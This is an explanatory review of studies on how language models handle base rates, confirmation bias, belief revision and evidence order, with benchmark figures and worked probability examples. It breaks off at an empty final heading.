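GPT-3.5 left out the prior in 82 per cent of its answers, and left out the sample in almost none. It often calculated how probable the draws were from each cage and simply chose the cage with the higher figure, which is pure base-rate neglect. It also miscalculated the likelihoods in 70 per cent of its answers. When the sample was four N and two G and the prior for A was 0.6 or 0.7, it often chose B. Neglecting the prior cannot produce that mistake, because the sample also favoured A.

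GPT-4 left out the prior in only 1.4 per cent of its answers. It usually identified Bayes' rule as the right method, but it got the likelihoods wrong in 68 per cent of its answers and the posterior wrong in 72 per cent. Many of these errors were too small to change its choice of cage. GPT-4o got the posterior wrong in 22 per cent of its answers. It also sometimes calculated the posterior correctly and then chose the wrong cage. In one answer it put the probability of cage A at 2,612,736/4,200,459, which is 0.62, and chose B. In the answers checked by hand, GPT-4o left the posterior as a fraction like this one 17 times and chose the less probable cage in seven of those cases, but it never did so when it had converted the posterior to a decimal.

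From GPT-4 onwards, then, the models' errors were mostly arithmetic. The estimated coefficients support this reading. GPT-4 gave the prior more weight than the evidence when it chose between cages, but less when it stated probabilities. A consistent bias for or against the prior should have had the same direction in both tasks.

These models are old (GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024), and late-2026 models do urn arithmetic almost exactly. The results are still useful for showing how the errors changed. GPT-3.5 usually left out the prior, while its successors included it but then miscalculated.

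### Answers without working

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a collection of seven psychology experiments adapted for language models, includes a similar problem but asks for the answer directly. A wheel of fortune decides which of two urns a ball comes from. The model is told how the wheel is divided, what each urn contains and what colour the ball is, and estimates the probability that the ball came from a particular urn. By varying the wheel and the urns, the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to each.

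The researchers tested 35 models and described seven in detail, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, an early model from Anthropic. All seven estimated the probabilities well overall, but they gave the prior (the wheel) much more weight than the new evidence (the ball). People tend to give too little weight to both. The researchers scaled the weights so that 1 is the average person's weight, not an ideal reasoner's, so the result shows that the models favoured the prior more than people do, but not how far either weight was from the correct one.

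This is the opposite of GPT-3.5's error with the cages, and the form of the answer may explain the difference. The division of the wheel is already a probability, so a model that has to give a number at once can start from that figure and adjust it too little. A model that writes out its working may start with the sample and never get to the prior. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that accuracy rose by an average of 9 per cent when they told five of the models to break the problem into smaller steps first. Imran and colleagues found low slopes in base models, which also answered without any working, and this is consistent with the explanation.

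These models are also older, and few people would now use a model this way for a problem that needs calculation. But the results show why a claim that a model is conservative or neglects base rates should include how the model had to answer.

### Learning the base rate from coin flips

In the cage and urn problems, the prompt states the prior. A model also has priors from its training, which may be wrong. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* tested how such a prior changes as evidence comes in. The researchers gave small open models 50 variations of the phrase "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads, some heavily.

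The researchers then told the models about the coin's bias, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." The base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, almost regardless of the stated figure. Models further trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was close to 0 or 100 per cent. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in a family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

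Showing the models a series of flips worked much better. Three flips noticeably improved their predictions and more flips improved them further, although the match was still not perfect after 100. The people in Gigerenzer and colleagues' experiment also did better when they drew the sketches themselves. The resemblance may be superficial, because a base model continues text and has not been trained to treat a sentence as information it should use.

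The mathematics shows why enough flips can repair a bad prior. A prior about a coin can take the form of imaginary flips that a reasoner adds to the real ones:

estimated chance of heads = (imaginary heads + real heads) ÷ (all imaginary and real flips)

Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to having seen ten flips, seven of them heads, but the coin lands on heads 20 per cent of the time. Before any real flips, the model's estimate is 70 per cent. After ten real flips with two heads, it is 9/20, or 45 per cent. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it is 27/110, or about 25 per cent. A reasoner who updates perfectly from a poor prior can therefore give poor answers for some time, and the researchers attribute most of the models' errors to this.

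That conclusion is only partly convincing. To test the updating itself, the researchers showed each model 100 flips from a coin that favoured heads for the first half and tails for the second. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general shape of the models' predictions, but a version that discounts older flips fitted better. Before each new flip, this version multiplies the earlier counts by a number between 0 and 1. For an ideal reasoner who is sure the coin never changes, the number is 1.

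The best-fitting number varied from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.88, so after a long series the latest flip carries about 12 per cent of the total weight. For the version trained to follow instructions it was 0.47, so the latest flip carries more than half. Some discounting is sensible when a coin might change, as this one did. But four of the eight models gave the latest flip more weight than all the earlier ones combined, which is hard to defend for any coin. Giving the latest flip that much weight is the kind of base-rate neglect that produces recency in people. The researchers' description fits the models with numbers near 0.9 well and the others poorly.

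### Doctors, nurses and pilots

Base rates are more contentious when they concern groups of people. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2019) reported that people use base rates about men and women in their own judgments but condemn others for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the research with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials.

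The first experiment tested the models' own reasoning with a scenario in which a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that either the man or the woman had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate the posterior probability implied by its own estimates.

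Both models used base rates in their first answers. Claude's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was about 67 per cent, and GPT-4o's was about 73 per cent. After the news about the surgery, both models moved strongly towards the person who had operated. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reasoned about as well as people do.

However, the experiment could hardly test how the models balance a base rate against evidence. In at least 99 per cent of trials, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so whoever operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. If a model had instead estimated that 40 per cent of doctors and 2 per cent of nurses perform surgery, the ratio would be 20. With GPT-4o's prior, the posterior would then be 98 per cent if the man had operated and 88 per cent if the woman had. An experiment needs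 a finite ratio like this to show whether a model gives the prior the right weight.

The models' answers were not always consistent with their own percentages either. When Claude gave the percentages for doctors and nurses first, its posterior was exactly 100 per cent in all 210 trials. When it gave them last, its median posterior was 95 per cent. Question order also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people. A posterior of 95 per cent is inconsistent with the claim that 0 per cent of nurses operate, but it is probably the better judgment, because the zero looks like a careless way of writing "hardly any".

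### Do models condemn reasoning they use themselves?

In the other experiments, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and someone called Person X says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's average rating was 1.8 and Claude's was 1.0, the lowest possible, while people's average was 2.3.

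In another experiment, the models could award Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude typically gave 15 cents when Person X said the man and the woman were equally likely to be a doctor, and nothing when Person X said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount in both cases.

The last experiment combined the two tasks in one conversation. The model first judged which of two airline workers was the pilot and which the flight attendant, before and after learning that one of them had talked to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it rated Person X's remark about the doctors. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, close to neutral, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call the models' low ratings hypocrisy, because the models had themselves just used base rates about men and women.

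The charge is weaker against the models than against people. If no nurse ever performs surgery, then a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are both certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong to think the man is more likely to be one. When Vitali and Banaji asked the models directly in an earlier experiment, both models answered every time that the two were equally likely to be doctors. Their criticism of Person X was therefore consistent with their own answers. People tended to say that some nurses do perform surgery. If so, the base rate still matters after learning that both have performed surgery, and Person X may well be right.

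Vitali and Banaji also consider the defence that a listener may take Person X's remark as a sign of prejudice. They reply that the model had just produced an equivalent statement in the same conversation. But the two statements answer different questions. The model called the man the more likely pilot before it had any other information about the two workers. Once it was told that one of them had talked to air traffic control, its confidence in its answer was usually at least 95 per cent. Person X was comparing two people who had both already done the job's characteristic task.

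Better evidence of inconsistency comes from an experiment with other jobs. Person X said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done so, and made similar claims about putting out a fire and pouring concrete. Plenty of people who are not butchers carve pigs, so the base rate should count. Both models condemned Person X for all three jobs. People were milder than they had been about doctors, and did not clearly condemn the claim about construction workers. The models might still have had a reason to disagree with Person X, for instance if they thought that, among people who aren't butchers, men are also much more likely than women to carve pigs. Vitali and Banaji did not ask for the probabilities needed to check this.

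Such harsh ratings are hard to justify as judgments of accuracy. Claude gave Person X the lowest mark for accuracy in 99.6 per cent of trials, although the statement was at worst a slight overestimate of the difference between two people. The models marked the statement down on every scale, including those that concern only whether it is true, apparently because it was the kind of remark people disapprove of. Vitali and Banaji had predicted that Claude would rate more harshly than the other model because Anthropic trains it on an explicit list of values. It did, but two models from different companies differ in too many ways for the result to show that this training was responsible.

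### Stories and memorised answers

The classic word problems for testing base-rate neglect, such as the Cab Problem, are poor tests of a language model in their original wording. The Cab Problem has appeared in books and articles for decades, usually with its solution, so a model that gives the correct answer of 41 per cent may have memorized it rather than applied Bayes' rule.

Changing the numbers separates these possibilities. If 30 per cent of the cabs are Green and the witness is still right 80 per cent of the time, the posterior odds are 4 × 30/70, so the correct answer is 63 per cent. A model that answers 41 per cent has reproduced the memorised answer to the original problem, one that answers 80 per cent has not used the base rate, and one that answers 30 per cent has not used the witness's testimony.

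A harder variation keeps the numbers but makes the citywide base rate irrelevant. For example, 85 per cent of the city's cabs could be Blue, but with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs on the road that night and equally careful drivers. The correct prior is then 50 per cent and the correct answer is 80 per cent, which is the wrong answer to the original problem. A model that has learned to multiply by any base rate in the story would get this wrong.

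Mu and colleagues made a simpler change to the cage problem, replacing the cages with ponds and the balls with fish. Accuracy went from 63 to 69 per cent for GPT-3.5, from 85 to 83 for GPT-4 and from 94 to 92 for GPT-4o, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models were therefore not relying heavily on the words "cage" and "ball", although 100 trials per model are too few to detect a difference of a few points. The test left the structure of the problem intact, so it could not show whether the models would notice that a base rate had become irrelevant.

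*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of stories about judgments and decisions, each written in two versions, one with a feature that tends to bias people and one without it. The feature shifted the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B by about 3 to 8 percentage points on average, and a prompt that warned against biased reasoning slightly reduced accuracy. But these averages combine base-rate problems with three other biases, such as the reluctance to abandon a project after spending money on it, so they don't show how much of the shift came from neglecting base rates. The results are also limited to models from 2024.

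Story problems also require more of the model than urn problems. It has to identify the base rate as relevant, pick it out from the other details and use it. GPT-3.5's answers show that a model can fail at this stage even when the prompt states the base rate plainly. Base-rate neglect has also appeared in poker, and in a research system that dropped its prior when it weighed scientific evidence.

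## Do models seek and accept evidence against their own hypotheses?

In the cage and urn problems, the experimenter chooses the evidence and the model only has to weigh it. A doctor or a scientist also has to decide which tests to run, and usually favours some hypothesis while running them. Researchers use "confirmation bias" for three different faults in this kind of work: choosing tests that the favoured hypothesis should pass, learning more from welcome results than from unwelcome ones, and keeping a conclusion after losing the reason for it. A model can have one of these faults without the others. (Clinging to an answer against someone's advice and favouring an expected verdict when judging another AI system are related problems with experiments of their own.)

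### Guessing the rule

Wason's students mostly tested triples that fitted their own guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an adapted version of the 2-4-6 task. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of eleven set-ups.

Each game starts with a triple that fits a hidden rule, such as 12, −36, −36 when the rule is "all numbers are even". In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a new triple, and is told whether the triple fits, but not whether the guess is right. Suppose it guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. Trying 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6 would get a yes each time, but wouldn't show whether the guess is right. Trying 2, 4, 6 would also get a yes, which would refute the guess because the last two numbers differ.

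To score the tests, another model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess. If the triple fitted, the test counted as confirming. The researchers ran 80 games per set-up and made sure every starting triple fitted at least four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3".

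The results in the table are percentages. The last three columns show how often the model found the rule, first with the ordinary prompt and then with each of two remedies from research on people.

| | Confirming tests, ordinary prompt | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 21 | 36 | 40 |
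| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 76 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | 73 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 73 | 78 | 78 |
| *Without reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58 | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 11 | 16 | 14 |

Most tests were confirming in every set-up. Models that made fewer confirming tests tended to find the rule more often, as Wason's students did. But reasoning made all three Qwen3 models more successful even though it also increased their share of confirming tests, so confirming tests cannot be the only thing that held them back. The percentages also give more weight to failed games, because a solved game counts only tests up to the first correct guess, while an unsolved game counts all 45, including any the model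 makes after settling on a wrong rule.

### What the remedies achieved

In Think-in-Opposites, the model must pick one feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. In Dual-Goal, it must find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which do not. A triple that doesn't fit the hidden rule is then an example of the MED rule, which the model is also trying to find.

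With reasoning, average success rose from 42 per cent to 55 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and 57 per cent with Dual-Goal. Without reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent to 25 per cent with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13 per cent with Dual-Goal. The paper's abstract reports an improvement "from 42% to 56%", which matches only the results with reasoning.

The remedies usually reduced the share of confirming tests. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, it fell from 88 per cent to 65 with Think-in-Opposites and 56 with Dual-Goal. The remedies may also have helped in other ways, since Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50 to 59 per cent without changing its share of confirming tests. That prompt gives the model a systematic way to vary its triples, which could help whether or not the triples fit its guess.

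Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test this way without the prompt. They collected the tests that Qwen3-32B chose under Think-in-Opposites in 1,600 games and trained the same model to imitate them. Its success rate with the ordinary prompt rose from 41 to 64 per cent on rules it had not trained on. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 21 to 35 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B reached 59 per cent when it imitated the larger model's Think-in-Opposites tests and 44 per cent when it imitated the tests the larger model chose with the ordinary prompt, so part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

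The training also seemed to help with mathematics. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the researchers told models when an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts. Qwen3-8B solved 60 per cent of the problems with the training and 33 per cent without it. The larger model's gain was too small to rule out chance. These results are weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because a model could also solve more problems just by varying its attempts more.

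### When a confirming test is the better test

In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a confirming test, which tries an example that fits the guess, can also refute the guess. This can't happen with the typical guess in Wason's task, "goes up by two", because every triple that fits it also fits the true rule, "increases". But if the guess were "increases" and the true rule were "goes up by two", the confirming test 1, 5, 20 would get a no and refute the guess. A disconfirming test such as 5, 3, 1 would also get a no, but that is consistent with the guess. No disconfirming test could refute this guess, because every triple that doesn't fit it doesn't fit the true rule either.

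A guess often overlaps only partly with the true rule. Suppose there are 1,000 possible triples, the guess and the true rule each cover 100, and 50 triples fit both. A confirming test, picked at random from the 100 triples that fit the guess, has a 50 per cent chance of refuting it. A disconfirming test, picked at random from the other 900, refutes the guess only if it hits one of the 50 that fit the true rule, a chance of under 6 per cent. Confirming tests therefore make sense when the thing a person is looking for is rare.

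Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the point and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but only some of them are. The starting triples use numbers between −99 and 100. In that range, "at least one odd number" covers seven eighths of all triples, but "all end with 1" covers one in 1,000 and "all cube numbers" about one in 11,000. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 56 per cent of the games about number properties, such as primes and cubes, but only 7 per cent of those about odd and even numbers. Klayman and Ha's argument predicts a difference in this direction, although a starting triple like −27, 8, 27 also makes the rule easy to guess.

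A further experiment comes closer to answering the objection. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning, a list of 12 equally likely rules and only four tests. Less one-sided testing was still correlated with success, but only modestly (0.34). Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests for the two larger models, but success stayed at 79 per cent for one and rose from 77 to 79 per cent for the other. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement. Another possibility is that success depends on how well a test separates the remaining rules, which the ratio does not measure. The study shows that models test one-sidedly and often get stuck, but it doesn't establish how one-sided a good tester would be.

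### Causes that work only together

Assuming the wrong kind of rule can also ruin an experiment. Developmental psychologists study this with a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The machine may need just one blicket (an "any" rule) or all of them at once (an "all" rule). Someone who expects an "any" rule may try the objects one at a time. If the true rule is "all", the machine never turns on, and it looks as though none of the objects matters.

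In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language agents (models that choose their own actions) a text version of this task. According to the summary in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the agents reliably identified "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. Adults often make the same mistake, while preschool children readily infer an "all" rule when the evidence supports it.

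The experiments that established the adult bias had people watch demonstrations rather than run their own tests. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) therefore compared choosing one's own tests with watching someone else's. Choosing tests did not consistently help the models, and on "all" rules they did worse than the best human explorers.

Models resemble adults in only some kinds of causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 models on problems in which two causes can produce one effect. Most did not share people's typical errors and followed rules more strictly than people do.

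Jhaveri and colleagues used the blicket task as well. Think-in-Opposites raised success by an average of 9 percentage points for models with reasoning, and had almost no effect on models without it. Training Qwen3-32B on number triples also raised its success on the blicket task from 57 to 77 per cent, without any special prompt.

### Learning from wins and losses

Even a reasoner who chooses good tests can learn too little from disappointing results. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) studied this with imaginary slot machines. The main model, Claude 1.2, visited four casinos 24 times each and chose between two machines on each visit. Every machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, and the prompt listed all earlier results.

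The researchers then fitted a standard formula from psychology to the model's choices:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

Claude's learning rate averaged 0.86 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.08 for payouts that were worse. If Claude valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise that estimate to 46.5 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 23. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also learned asymmetrically, and people show a milder form of the same bias.

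In another version of the task, the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid. Claude still learned more from good news than from bad news about the machine it had chosen, but it did the opposite for the machine it had rejected. Both tendencies support the choice already made, so psychologists call this confirmation bias rather than optimism. When the prompt said that someone else had made the choices, the asymmetry disappeared.

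These learning rates are inferred from choices rather than stated beliefs, so they depend on the formula being right. The formula has no separate term for a tendency to repeat the last choice, so a model with that tendency would look like one that ignores losses.

The asymmetry may also be a sensible way to play. Schubert and colleagues trained other artificial agents specifically to earn as much as possible in such games, and the agents developed the same patterns. Such training tends to produce near-optimal strategies. A lopsided learner can still earn well if it ranks the machines correctly, but its estimates of the odds will be poor. If a machine pays out with probability p, the formula settles on average at this estimate of p:

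estimate = 0.86p ÷ (0.86p + 0.08(1 − p))

This learner would estimate that a machine that pays 25 per cent of the time pays 78 per cent of the time, and that one that pays 75 per cent of the time pays 97 per cent. It would still rank the better machine higher, but its probability estimates would be poor.

### Keeping a conclusion after its support has gone

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. For example, a model told that titanium tools are generally heavy and that the kitylu, an invented tool, is made of titanium should conclude that the kitylu is heavy. If it then learns that the kitylu is an exception, it should withdraw that conclusion.

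The researchers generated 900 conversations with more than 18,000 questions and used a program to work out the correct answer at every step. "Default" problems use chains of general rules like the one about titanium. "Inheritance" problems use categories whose properties pass down to subcategories unless something blocks the inheritance. The researchers tested nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

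The main measure uses updates that arrive when the model's latest answer is yes. A congruent update supports that answer, and an incongruent one defeats it.

BiasGap = accuracy after congruent updates − accuracy after incongruent updates

The table shows the accuracies as percentages, and the gaps in percentage points, for seven of the ten set-ups.

| | Default: congruent | Default: incongruent | Default: BiasGap | Inheritance: BiasGap |
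|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 93.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 66.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 22.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 95.4 | 96.1 | −0.7 | 30.7 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type that the researchers could test. The size of these significant gaps varied considerably between models, and the gap for Qwen3-32B with reasoning was only 0.8 points.

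A large gap can have several causes. After a congruent update, the right answer is normally the yes that the model has just given. A model that always repeated its last answer would therefore score 100 per cent after congruent updates and 0 after incongruent ones, and so would a model that always said yes. Only the first would show a bias towards its existing beliefs. The analysis leaves out cases in which the model said no and then received supporting evidence, which would distinguish the two.

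The instructions may also explain some of the errors. Those for inheritance problems included a rule to answer "no" if something blocked the property, but those for default problems had no such rule. A careful reader could reasonably say that, once the kitylu is an exception, its weight is unknown, but DERELAB counts only "no" as correct. This could be why GPT-5-mini was almost perfect on inheritance problems and so poor on default problems. When the correct answer to a default problem changed between the start and the end, GPT-5-mini finished with its original answer only 2 per cent of the time, which suggests little resistance to revising. GPT-5.1 did so 43 per cent of the time, which looks more like a failure to revise.

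### Labelling the evidence correctly but keeping the answer

In the default problems, the researchers also asked whether each update strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of incongruent updates as weakening, but answered correctly about the hypothesis after only 20 per cent of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. Sadhu and colleagues describe these models as knowing that the evidence weakens the hypothesis but still answering yes. Some of the mismatch may again come from "unknown" answers, which Llama 3.1 70B gave often.

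The researchers reran six models with the question order reversed, asking for the label first. Gemma 4 31B then recognised 26 per cent of the weakening updates, down from 97, and Qwen3-32B recognised 41 per cent, down from 80. Much of their apparent understanding therefore depended on having just answered the main question. The BiasGap, however, stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew for the other five models, with Gemma 4 26B going from no gap to one of 26 points. The rerun did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the two models with the largest mismatches.

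As with the urn problems, the answer format matters, because the instructions required a single word and so left a model without a reasoning mode no room to work through the chain of rules. Reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on default problems, so GPT-5.1's score of 3.5 per cent in its standard mode is a poor guide to how well it could do with reasoning.

Changing an answer too easily is also a fault. In the easier inheritance problems with branching categories, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36 per cent of irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 did so after about 1 per cent. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 older models and found that those good at revising often did worse when no revision was needed. *DeltaLogic* tested small models by editing a premise after they had answered. Qwen3-1.7B kept its old answer in 60 per cent of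 the cases where it should have changed it, though the sample had only 30 problems in all.

### A standard without probabilities

Logicians have a general standard for what to keep and what to give up. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, their model and its descendants still form the core of the field. It treats beliefs as a set of sentences, along with everything that follows from them, and has no degrees of confidence. Rational revision has to satisfy a list of conditions called postulates. Besides requiring that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs, the basic postulates are:

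- **Success:** after the revision, you believe the new information.
- **Consistency:** your beliefs do not contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- **Inclusion:** you add only what follows from your old beliefs and the new information together.
- **Vacuity:** if the new information is compatible with your old beliefs, you keep them all.
- **Extensionality:** two statements that are logically equivalent have the same effect.

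Suppose you believe that the cab in an accident was Green, that all Green cabs are electric, and that the accident happened on a Friday. You then learn that the cab ran on diesel. Success requires you to accept this, and Consistency requires you to give up either the cab's colour or the generalisation about Green cabs. The postulates don't determine which. You should still believe the accident happened on a Friday, but the basic postulates don't require that, because Vacuity applies only when the new information is compatible with what you believed. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the basic postulates "much too permissive" on their own, and logicians have added others.

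*AGM-Bench* uses these five postulates and a sixth, Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs, like the one about Friday, to remain unchanged. (Some logicians use "Preservation" as another name for Vacuity.) The benchmark also tests repeated revision, which the original postulates barely constrain, using conditions that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in the 1990s. One of these conditions covers news that contradicts earlier news. If you hear that the cab was Green and then that it was Blue, you should believe what you would have believed after hearing only that it was Blue.

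Seven models worked through 2,400 artificial scenarios. All usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they regularly broke Inclusion, by drawing conclusions that did not follow, and Preservation, by changing beliefs that the new information did not affect. Over several revisions, they made opposite errors, keeping information that had been withdrawn and dropping beliefs that they should have kept.

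Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. In DERELAB, however, Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled rarely stuck to an outdated answer over a whole conversation. The tasks and models differ too much to show whether reasoning generally helps with long series of revisions.

Meeting the AGM postulates is not always a sign of good judgment. The Success postulate requires a model to accept all new information, so a model that believes whatever it read last would satisfy it. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this complete deference to new information among the standard criticisms of the theory. In the Cab Problem, for example, the witness is wrong one time in five, so a sensible listener accepts that the witness said "Green" without necessarily accepting that the cab was Green.

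An ideal Bayesian can also break the postulates. Suppose someone believes a statement when they consider it at least 90 per cent likely, and they think there is a 92 per cent chance that the cab was Green. They then get a clue that is twice as likely if the cab was Blue as if it was Green, which lowers the probability of Green to 85 per cent. The clue is compatible with a Green cab, so Vacuity requires them to keep believing that the cab was Green, but by the 90 per cent standard they no longer do.

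## Does the order or number of messages change the conclusion?

An ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion regardless of the order in which it receives independent pieces of evidence, and it gives no extra weight to repeated evidence. Language models don't reliably meet either standard, and their belief updating tends to get worse as an interaction goes on.

### When order should matter

Adding a clue to the Cab Problem shows why the order of evidence normally doesn't affect the conclusion. The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85, and the witness's testimony multiplies them by 4. Suppose the police also find a scrape of paint that is twice as likely if the cab was Blue, which halves the odds. The probability of Green starts at 15 per cent and ends at 26 per cent in either order, after rising to 41 per cent if the witness comes first or falling to 8 per cent if the paint does.

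This calculation assumes that the clues are independent given the colour of the cab, meaning that if you knew the colour, one clue would not help you predict the other. Without independence, the weight of each clue depends on the clues before it. Suppose a second witness also says Green, but is only repeating the first. If you know about the copying, whichever witness you hear first multiplies the odds by 4 and the other leaves them unchanged, so the final odds are the same in either order.

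Reordering the messages should change the final answer only when the order itself carries information. A fever that began before a patient took a new drug has a different likely cause from one that began afterwards. If someone may have swapped the coin halfway through a series of flips, the later flips better predict the next one.

Statisticians call a series of observations exchangeable if every reordering of the same results is equally probable. Flips of a single coin are exchangeable, unlike daily temperatures. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a forecaster who treats an endless series as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian learning about a fixed unknown quantity, such as the coin's bias. A model whose predictions depend on the order of the flips therefore can't be following Bayes' rule exactly for a coin with a fixed bias.

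### Right on average, wrong each time?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company has a model generate the other 50 results to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients is arbitrary, so it should not matter whose results the model generates first. By the martingale property, the model's forecast also should not change, on average, after it generates some of the results, because they add no new information.

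The researchers tested that property rather than reshuffling the evidence. They showed models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the series. Over 25 further flips, most models behaved as a Bayesian would, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more drifted. The researchers recognise that part of that drift may come from small lapses adding up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going astray at each flip has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63 per cent chance within 100. But most models also failed a 50-step test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a 40-step test with invented patients.

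Kossen and colleagues found in the same year that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, according to Filbry and colleagues. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are sensitive to order and ask how much harm this does. Their title suggests that a model can be right on average across the possible orders but wrong in each one. For example, if the correct probability is 70 per cent, a model might answer 90 with the evidence in one order and 50 with it reversed. The average is correct, but a user who asks once gets a wrong answer. Two people with the same evidence could reach different conclusions, with no sign that the order was responsible.

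Chlon and colleagues split a model's error into two parts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

average divergence of single answers = divergence of the averaged answer + cost of order

In the example, the divergence is 0.15 for the answer of 90 per cent and 0.08 for the answer of 50 per cent, an average of 0.12. Averaging the two answers gives 70 per cent, which has a divergence of 0, so all of the error comes from the order of the messages.

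With real models and long series of coin flips, this loss of accuracy was small. After 256 flips, the predictions of Qwen 2.5 7B had an average divergence of 0.020 bits (the same measure with logarithms to base 2). A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 58 per cent chance of heads does about as badly. When the researchers averaged the predictions over different orders, the divergence was only about 0.002 bits. The title therefore describes this case fairly well, but it fits less well when evidence is scarce. After four draws from a series with four possible symbols, even the averaged predictions had a divergence of more than 0.1 bits.

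The researchers traced the order effect to how models track position. Models attach position information to every token, which distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". When the researchers restarted the position numbers at each example, predictions in the coin-type task varied 21 times less between orders, but the same change badly hurt performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. Developers therefore can't simply remove position information from a model that also has to follow a story or a conversation.

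### Primacy or recency?

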